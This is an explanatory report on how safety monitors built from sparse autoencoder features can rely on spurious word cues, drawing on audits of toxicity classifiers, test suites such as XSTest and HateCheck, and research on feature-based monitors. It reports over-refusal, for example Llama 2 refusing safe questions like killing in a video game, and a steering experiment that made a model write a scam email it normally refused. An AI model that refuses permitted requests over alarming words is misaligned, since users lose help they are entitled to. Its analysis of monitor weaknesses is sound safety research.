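# Spurious word cues in safety classifiers built from sparse dictionary features

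## How a sparse feature becomes a safety classifier, and what a spurious word cue is

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a prompt to a language model, or the model's answer, is harmful. Many such classifiers use only the text. A feature monitor uses the numbers that the language model computes while processing the text. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), first breaks these numbers into thousands or millions of components. People can often name what a component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm or errors in code. If a component represents killing or poisons, a developer can set an alarm for when it becomes active. Classifiers of toxic language are known to flag harmless text because of particular words. Whether feature monitors do the same depends on what their components respond to and how developers combine them.

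### From text to sparse features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers then update the list one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

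Here $h_{\ell-1}$ holds the lists that enter the layer, $\mathrm{Attn}$ is attention, which moves information between tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a block that transforms each token's list separately. Every layer adds to the list, so the list is a running sum, known as the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector. In the monitored language models, the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

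The individual entries of such vectors are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions.

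It has two halves. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right).$$

The vector $x$ is the activation at one token, $i$ numbers the features from 1 to $F$, $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned direction, $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the strength of sparse feature $i$ at that token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

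$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i,$$

where $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ contributes and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is another offset. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert_2 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which applies to every active feature and is weighted by $\lambda$. It includes the length of the decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Newer variants instead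 limit which features can be active. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ strongest features at each token, and JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A monitor built only on features therefore has no access to the remaining variance, which could be up to 35%. Training also involves no judgement about harm. It favours features that help to reconstruct activations with few active features, so a feature for harmful intent will appear only if it helps to do this.

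### How features get their labels

A newly trained feature is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20. Because there are millions of features, language models do most of the naming. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe the usual procedure in a March 2025 research update. A model receives the strongest examples, samples from each range of weaker activation, and some random texts that do not activate the feature, then writes a description. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly the feature activates on each of a set of new texts. The feature's interpretability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

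Labels made in this way can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". A subtler problem, which matters more for safety, is that different features can get the same label. In ordinary text, the word "kill" and talk of killing mostly appear together, so a feature that tracks the word and a feature that tracks the act would have much the same top 20 texts, and both would be labelled "killing". Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of features for dangerous subjects, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

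### Three kinds of feature monitor, and the dense probe

The simplest monitor uses one feature. A developer picks a feature $i$ and a threshold $c$, and the monitor flags a text when $f_i > c$. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring for a specific feature as a possible use of a good dictionary.

A developer can also add up a chosen set of features. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, did this to stop a harmful answer while a model is still writing it. They took example conversations with a safe or unsafe label, recorded each feature's highest activation in each conversation, and gave feature $j$ the score

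$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\mathrm{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\mathrm{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\mathrm{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\mathrm{safe}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of those values in each group and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A high score means that the feature is reliably stronger in unsafe conversations. They kept the best features, typically 32. At each new token the monitor multiplies every chosen feature's strength by its $s_j$, adds the products and stops the answer if the sum passes a threshold. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, and it needs no labels for single tokens, but labelled conversations still determine which features count and how much.

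The most flexible design is a sparse classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features by how far their average activation differed between two classes of text, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i f_i)}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of the positive class, $b$ an offset, and $w_i$ the weight on feature $i$. An L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of the weights, pushes many of them to exactly zero. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent safety example, with 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts from the public collection WildGuardMix and a penalty that is mostly L1. A small decision tree can take the place of the regression. In October 2024 Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, showed one for bioweapons prompts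 that used three features: mentions of dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable.

A dense probe omits the SAE and fits the same kind of regression directly to the activation vector $x$, with one weight per entry. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares the two approaches for detecting malicious prompts to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using classifiers on either the raw activations or 131,072 sparse features, both taken at the last token of the user's message.

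A single-feature monitor at one token is a linear test on the activations, like a dense probe, because the encoder formula implies that $f_i(x)$ exceeds a positive threshold $c$ exactly when $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ does. The two differ in how they get their directions. A dense probe learns from examples of harm and can use any direction that separates them from the rest. A feature's direction comes from the reconstruction of general text, so the developer can only choose among the directions in the dictionary. However, the developer can inspect a short list of weights on named features, whereas a dense probe has thousands of weights on unnamed entries.

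### From token scores to a verdict

A sparse feature has a value at every token, but a safety classifier usually judges a whole prompt, so each feature's values must be reduced to one. Max-pooling takes the feature's highest activation over all tokens. Fang and colleagues used it to select features because specific keywords or short phrases often trigger safety risks. The main alternative is to use the feature's value at the last token, on the grounds that attention has by then gathered information from the entire prompt.

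The choice between max-pooling and a last-token reading matters for word cues. In a question that begins "How do I kill a", a feature's strength at "kill" can't depend on whether the next noun is a person or a computer process, because information travels only forwards. Max-pooling keeps the feature's highest value, so nothing later in the sentence can lower it. A last-token reading at least allows the noun to affect the result.

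Results with max-pooling are mixed. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that it gave their classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. The classifier did better on synthetic test prompts but worse on prompts written by people, and they suspected it had overfitted to the synthetic data. Smith and colleagues got their best results from max-pooling when detecting harmful intent, but using the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because information about harm accumulates there. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that good and bad results for sparse classifiers need not contradict each other, because studies can differ in representation, pooling, feature selection, classifier and baseline.

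Two measures of performance are common in this literature. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one. The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* sets the threshold so that the monitor flags at most 5% of the harmless prompts in a validation set. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would raise up to 50,000 false alarms. The 5% limit is also guaranteed only for prompts like those in the validation set. If few of them contain alarming words, a monitor can meet the limit and still flag nearly every harmless prompt that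 contains such words.

### When a word is fair evidence

A lexical cue is any word, phrase or surface form that raises or lowers a classifier's score. Such a cue can be legitimate evidence. When someone asks how to kill a neighbour, the word "kill" is part of what makes the request good evidence of intent.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) observes that researchers often speak of spurious correlations without defining them. The intuition is that these correlations are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. As a working test, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) counts the link between a word and a label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In its film-review example, a classifier gave the name of the actor Steven Seagal more weight than the word "failure".

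That test shows that actors' names are spurious cues, but it does not settle whether "kill" is one. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would change the correct label to the one in question. An actor's name scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but does not create one by itself, so even an ideal classifier must use it, together with its context. "Kill" can likewise be necessary without being sufficient, since replacing it with "greet" in the question about the neighbour removes the harm, but adding it to a question about software does not create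 any.

A word is legitimate evidence of harm when the classifier weighs it together with the rest of the text. A spurious word cue predicts the label in the training data but fails to when wording and harm vary independently. The word "kill" becomes such a cue when a classifier treats it as sufficient evidence of harm. Other cues, such as a dialect spelling or the name of a religious group, may not be evidence of harm at all. Audits of toxicity classifiers have found both kinds.

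Each kind needs a different test. For an irrelevant word, a tester swaps the word and checks that the score doesn't change. That test doesn't work for a word like "kill", because swapping it should change the score. The tester has to keep the word and change the context, but the new context may cause errors of its own. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and may rely on the words they share. On misleading pairs with many shared words, the model was right 93.6% of the time when the pairs came from the familiar dataset and 56.2% when they came from a challenge set with unfamiliar grammar.

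### Four prompts

This invented example follows the method of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts with minimal changes, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process". The example adds a pair in plain wording. Suppose that a feature labeled "killing" responds only to the word, that the monitor uses max-pooling, and that it flags anything above 4.

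| Prompt | Wording | Intent | Feature score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a neighbour without getting caught? | alarming | harmful | 8 | flagged, correctly |
| How do I kill a Python process that has frozen? | alarming | harmless | 8 | flagged, wrongly |
| What can I put in my aunt's tea so that she never wakes up? | plain | harmful | 0 | passed, wrongly |
| What can I put in my aunt's tea so that she sleeps better? | plain | harmless | 0 | passed, correctly |

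The two questions with "kill" get the same score because the feature peaks at that word and the text up to it is identical. The monitor makes one false alarm and misses one threat. Moving the threshold cannot help, because any value that allows the programmer's question also allows the one about killing a neighbour. The AUROC over the four prompts is 0.5, no better than chance.

Now drop the two middle rows, so that every harmful prompt is alarming and every harmless one plain. The same monitor makes no errors and its AUROC is 1.0. Real test sets lie somewhere in between. If a share $q$ of the harmful prompts have alarming wording and the same share of the harmless ones have plain wording, a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one with probability $q^2$ and ties with it with probability $2q(1-q)$. So

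$$\mathrm{AUROC} = q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2q(1-q) = q.$$

With $q = 0.98$, the monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 2%, within a 5% limit. It still flags every harmless prompt that contains the word and misses every harmful prompt that lacks it.

In principle, more features could fix this. A sparse classifier might give a "software" feature a negative weight and so stop flagging the Python question. But if "kill" accompanies harm throughout the training data, the killing feature already fits the labels, and the sparsity penalty discourages adding features that don't improve the fit. Training a dense probe on the same prompts doesn't favor a direction for intent over a direction for the word either. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, name trigger words among the patterns that such probes learn.

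Testing a classifier on new prompts from the same sources does not expose a spurious word cue. Smith and colleagues distinguish noise, which fails on any new data, from spurious correlations, which keep working until the kind of data changes. Fomin measured the effect of such a change using 18 datasets of prompts, many of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin kept each dataset in turn out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Using sparse features did not prevent the problem. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the most important features got their weight from the presence of particular datasets in training. Some of these shortcuts involve layout, such as the formatting of e-mails, so the figures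 do not measure word cues alone.

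## What audits of toxicity classifiers found about trigger words, identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers score comments and posts for abusive language, and websites use the scores to remove posts or send them to human moderators. Most learn from examples that people have labelled. Since 2017, audits have repeatedly found spurious word cues in these classifiers. The auditors also built tests that work on any classifier that outputs a score, including a feature monitor.

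### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) was an early audit from Jigsaw, the Alphabet subsidiary behind the comment-scoring service Perspective. It examined a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions of the network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The cause was the training data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Homosexual" and "queer" were similarly overrepresented in toxic comments, while "atheist" and "feminist" were not.

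These frequencies explain why the network learned the cue. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. By Bayes' rule, the toxic share of comments containing "gay" was therefore about

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58.$$

A classifier that labeled every comment containing the word as toxic would be right more often than wrong. The network could also have used the context, but the training data had so few harmless comments containing the word that doing so would have reduced its error only slightly.

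To measure the fault, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with common identity terms. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless with any term, and "I hate all [term]" is always toxic. The resulting 77,000 examples were half toxic and half harmless. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if the classifier makes more errors with one term than with another, the difference comes from the term.

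They then tried to repair the classifier by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. This brought the proportion of toxic examples among those containing each term into line with the proportion in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. The differences in false-positive rate between terms, summed over all the terms, fell by 29%, whereas they rose by 5% in a control model with 4,620 random passages. The usual measure of quality, AUROC on ordinary Wikipedia comments, was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it, so it did not reveal the fault or the improvement.

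### Dialect

Two audits from 2019 looked at African American English, a variety common among African Americans but not unique to them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the Perspective service scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in the dialect, at 95%.

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model built on census data and tweets with known locations. The estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier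 trained on the smaller collection predicted "offensive" for 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, meaning language typical of mostly white areas.

Overall accuracy, however, was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). This is compatible with the earlier result only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the African American English test tweets offensive. Mistakes on the few remaining tweets therefore barely affect the group's accuracy.

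The dialect estimates could be wrong, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American users "offensive".

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets. They used logistic regression on words and phrases of up to three words, so the classifiers could learn only lexical cues. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language was strongly black-aligned or white-aligned. In nearly every comparison, black-aligned tweets got negative labels more often. The largest gap came from the classifier trained on the 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues had also used. It labeled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive, against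 6.5% of white-aligned ones.

These test tweets had no abuse labels, so the gap could partly reflect a real difference in content. Davidson and colleagues addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest collection labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with a variant of a racial slur that African Americans often use innocuously, some gaps narrowed and a few reversed. Single trigger words therefore account for part of the disparity. Davidson and colleagues expect that more innocuous features of the dialect account for some of the rest, but they did not examine which words influenced the classifiers' predictions.

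Both audits trace the problem to how researchers collect and label tweets. Many datasets start with a search for words from a list of hateful terms. Speakers of African American English use some of those words more often than other people, and frequently without hostility, so the search returns too many of their tweets. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) reports a related pattern in the collection of 100,000 tweets, where one of two topics typical of abusive tweets was strongly associated with the dialect.

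Annotators add to the dialect bias. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them the likely dialect. When asked whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), workers who weren't told the dialect averaged 0.55 and those who were told averaged 0.44. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would reproduce this error. Choosing other annotators may not be enough. One of the five collections used by Davidson and colleagues had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, and the classifier trained on it still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

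The disparity persists in at least one widely used public model. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets from each dialect group and got average toxicity scores of 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for white-aligned English. Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless without checking them, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

### Measuring errors for one group

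In 2019 the Jigsaw team published metrics for finding errors that an overall score hides. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, divide a test set by label and by whether a text belongs to a group $g$, for example comments that mention a certain religion. Let $D_g^+$ and $D_g^-$ be the toxic and harmless texts in the group, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ those in the rest of the data, called the background. With AUC as another name for AUROC, the metrics are

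$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}(D_g^+ \cup D_g^-),$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}(D^+ \cup D_g^-),$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}(D^- \cup D_g^+).$$

Subgroup AUC measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless text within the group. BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC is low when harmless texts about the group score higher than toxic texts about other things, which leads to false alarms. BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) AUC is low when toxic texts about the group score lower than harmless texts about other things, which leads to misses.

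An invented test set of 1,000 comments shows why the overall figure is not enough.

| Comments | Label | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | harmless | 900 | 0.1 |
| Background | toxic | 40 | 0.6 |
| Background | toxic | 40 | 0.8 |
| Mention the group | harmless | 10 | 0.7 |
| Mention the group | toxic | 10 | 0.9 |

The 90 toxic and 910 harmless comments form 81,900 pairs. The classifier misorders only the pairs that combine a toxic comment at 0.6 with a harmless one at 0.7, so

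$$\text{overall AUC} = 1 - \frac{40 \times 10}{90 \times 910} \approx 0.995.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches every toxic comment and flags only 1.1% of the harmless ones, but that 1.1% includes all ten harmless comments that mention the group. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1.0, and only the BPSN AUC, at 0.5, shows the problem. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop the classifier from flagging those ten comments, but it would then miss half of the toxic comments that don't mention the group.

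An early version of Perspective had a fault of this type. On the template sentences, its subgroup AUC for the word "homosexual" was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so harmless sentences with the word usually scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups. A later version, trained with added harmless data, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments that people had labeled for toxicity and for the identities mentioned, and found more bias than on the templates. The later version was less biased on short comments, for which Jigsaw had added the most data, but differed little from the early one when the test included comments of all lengths.

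For a safety monitor, the group could be all prompts that contain "kill", with harmless questions about software as $D_g^-$. In the four-prompt example of the previous section, the monitor gave both "kill" questions the same score, so its subgroup AUC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them. Perspective had a different fault. It ranked sentences about gay people correctly but scored them all too high, which a separate threshold for the group could largely correct.

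### Test suites with matched wording

Group metrics need many labelled examples, and ordinary datasets contain few of the difficult ones. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests, an approach taken from software engineering, where testers check one function of a program at a time. The team based the tests on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, several of whom complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other eleven cover harmless text with similar wording, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every text. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten more languages.

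The suite shows which words a classifier handles badly and in what contexts. Perspective recognised at least 95% of explicit statements of hatred and all direct threats. It was right on only 3.8% of harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as "No [group] deserves to die", and on 15.6% of sentences that quote hate to denounce it. It handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because its training data had plenty of friendly swearing but little quoted hate. If so, a strong word becomes a spurious cue only when the training data contains few harmless uses of it.

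A second commercial service, SiftNinja, made no errors on neutral statements about identity groups, but it missed more than 90% of the examples of most kinds of explicit hate. A classifier can pass any test made only of harmless text by flagging almost nothing, so the suite needs both hateful and harmless text.

XSTest, whose team included some of the same researchers, applies the method to chatbot requests. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe questions of each of ten types, 250 in all. Some use a word in another sense ("execute a plan") or figuratively ("kill time"). Others keep the violent meaning but give it a harmless target, such as weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The rest are questions about definitions or historical events, nonsensical questions about discrimination, and requests for details of public or fictional figures. The team wrote only 200 unsafe counterparts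 because each unsafe question on discrimination or privacy is paired with two safe ones.

The suite measures refusals, which are not quite the same as classification errors. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. That fits many cases, but Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe setting even though its answers mostly acknowledged the setting. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "in a video game or in real life". Such a refusal may come from a strict policy about the subject rather than a misreading of the word. The same prompts test a classifier more directly, because it only labels requests as harmful or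 not.

### Commercial services and recent guard models

These faults were well documented by the time companies sold moderation as a standard service. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) checked whether the services had fixed them. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries, using texts from four research datasets, to systems from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective.

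The errors depended heavily on wording. HateXplain consists of short posts with much explicit vocabulary, and the false-positive rate on its harmless posts ranged from 41% for OpenAI to 77% for Google. On ToxiGen, whose machine-written statements mostly express prejudice without slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Perspective's threshold explains part of this pattern, since its scores held information about which statements were hateful (AUROC 0.83) that the cut-off didn't use, and its accuracy was 62%.

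Hartmann and colleagues masked parts of misclassified sentences to estimate how much each word had contributed to the score. "Gay", "jews" and "christians" were among the strongest contributors to false alarms, and "lucky", "health" and "brave" to misses. Among the 928 false alarms they then read, the share that were neutral sentences in which an identity term drove the score ranged from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. They also found a bias against most minority groups when they swapped one identity term for another, a kind of test proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019). The imbalance that Dixon and colleagues described is still present in research data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with a neutral term for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". It is plausible that the same imbalance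 caused the companies' errors, but this remains a guess because they do not publish their training data.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (October 2026) argued that false alarms and misses both happen because moderation systems judge a message by its vocabulary and form, when they should judge what it does, such as threatening someone or demanding secrecy. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models (language models trained to moderate). The test cases paired harmful and harmless texts with similar wording. For each language, they compared each system's AUROC with the accuracy of an individual native speaker, averaged over the harmful and the harmless cases. The systems scored lower in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages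 but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

The result makes it hard to argue that better models have fixed the problem of trigger words. It is weaker evidence for the single cause, because a system that barely understands Arabic would also score near chance, whatever cues it used. Sabadin and colleagues also claim that a system built to recognise behaviour would serve languages more evenly, but they say this remains untested because suitable test sets do not exist.

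### A repair that reversed the cue

The usual fix is to add harmless examples of the affected words, but this can overcorrect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) studied two toxicity classifiers built on the language model BERT: Toxic-BERT, which had a known bias against identity terms, and Debiased-BERT, whose training was meant to remove it. The last layer of such a classifier computes a weighted sum of hundreds of internal features. Wong and colleagues replaced it with a sparse layer that used only a few features, which lowered accuracy on toxic comments by about one percentage point. They then made word clouds of the terms that activated each of these features, which came from the network itself and not from an SAE.

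In Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that counted towards toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, they were absent from those clouds but made up 43% of the clouds for features that counted against toxicity. To check whether identity words made the debiased model treat sentences as harmless, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse version had classified correctly. The sparse version then classified 74.4% of them as harmless. With the original last layer, 62.2% of the same sentences were still classified as harmless after the word was added, so the full model had the fault too. The size of the effect is less clear. In the three examples they print, the score started at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and fell by at most 0.06.

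Adding data to correct a word's association with toxicity can overshoot. If the word becomes rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, then by Bayes' rule it becomes evidence of harmlessness, and training still favors using it without its context. Dixon and colleagues guarded against this by matching the toxic share of comments containing each term to the toxic share of the whole dataset. A test for false alarms alone would miss the reversal, because harmless texts with the word correctly score low. Toxic texts with the word now score too low, which the BNSP AUC can detect.

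### What applies to monitors built on activations

Skewed word counts like those in the Wikipedia comments can bias any classifier that learns from labelled examples, including dense probes and feature monitors such as NExT-Guard, whose developers used labels to choose and weight the features. If a religion comes up mostly in the unsafe examples, a feature for that religion will rank high for the same reason that "gay" did. A developer who picks one feature by its name avoids this problem but relies on the name being accurate.

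Errors from annotators misreading a dialect are more specific to toxicity, because offence depends on who is speaking and to whom, which a tweet alone often does not reveal. Labels for whether a prompt asks how to make a nerve agent probably contain fewer errors of this kind, though annotators can still mistake an alarming word for a dangerous request.

The tests work regardless of how a classifier came to use a word. Group AUCs require only scores and reliable labels, and matched prompts can reveal reliance on a word in a hand-written keyword list as easily as in a trained network. Some messages are ambiguous without context, however, and no choice of features or training data removes that limit. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old by an unknown adult or by an older sibling planning a surprise. A language model that receives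 only that sentence computes the same activations in both cases, so a monitor can distinguish them only if the model's input also includes the conversation or identifies the sender.

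## The case for monitoring with sparse features

The toxicity classifiers in these audits learned from labelled text, so they could pick up any word that tended to accompany the label. Proponents of feature monitors give four reasons to expect better. Sparse features match concepts that the language model uses, so a monitor could respond to the idea of poisoning someone and not just to the word "poison". A classifier limited to a few of these concepts is less likely to learn coincidental patterns in its training data. People can read the list of features and see what the classifier relies on. The classifier's errors may also differ from those of other safeguards, so that it catches some of what they miss.

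### Features as concepts

Much of the evidence that sparse features match concepts rather than particular words comes from Templeton and colleagues. Many of their features responded to the same concept in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Another feature responded both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of such flaws.

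The features also influence what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write. This shows that the model uses the feature, but the feature might still be unreliable for detecting scams because it could also be active on a bank's warning about them.

The same dictionary also contains features for words. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in many languages, and one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges. Whether a monitor responds to the concept or the word therefore depends on which features the developer picks. The dictionary may also lack a clean feature for the concept. Barez and colleagues explain that an SAE can recover a model's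 concepts only if the model stores them as sparse combinations of directions, and that poor settings can cause features to duplicate or absorb one another.

Templeton and colleagues found features for biological weapons, backdoors in code and deception, and hoped that such features might one day help to detect dangerous behaviour reliably. They wrote that many features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any of them is. For the safety features, they mostly show the texts that activate each one most strongly. These examples do not show how often a feature would flag harmless text.

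### Less room for accidents

A classifier with fewer weights is less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data. A linear classifier with $n$ weights and an offset can reproduce any labelling of $n+1$ texts, unless their vectors all lie on one hyperplane. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so without a penalty on the weights it could fit about 4,000 randomly labelled prompts perfectly. A classifier on 32 fixed features could do this for only 33. Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons classifiers offer some preliminary support. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90.

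In practice, developers rarely fix the 32 features in advance. A developer who uses labels to choose them from a dictionary of 131,072 has more than $10^{128}$ possible sets, which restores some of the freedom to fit accidental patterns in the data.

Limiting the number of features a classifier uses makes it harder to learn accidental patterns in the training data that take many weights to express, such as the quirks of individual prompts. The limit helps less with spurious word cues, because a cue may need only one weight, such as the weight on a "kill" feature.

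### Monitors that people can read

Templeton and colleagues compared features with simple probes made from the same few examples. To get each probe, they subtracted the model's activations on texts without a concept from its activations on texts with it. They then looked at the texts that scored highest on each probe, as they did for features, but could not interpret any of the probes. They note that this result covers only probes made from a handful of examples. Bricken and colleagues used interpretable features to look for faults in a classifier's training data.

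Other researchers are less confident about interpreting SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts sparse features to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The developers chose these features without using the automatic labels, because current labelling is too limited. After inspecting the top 25 features in Llama-3.1-8B, they concluded that interpreting individual features as explanations of behaviour "remains quite challenging".

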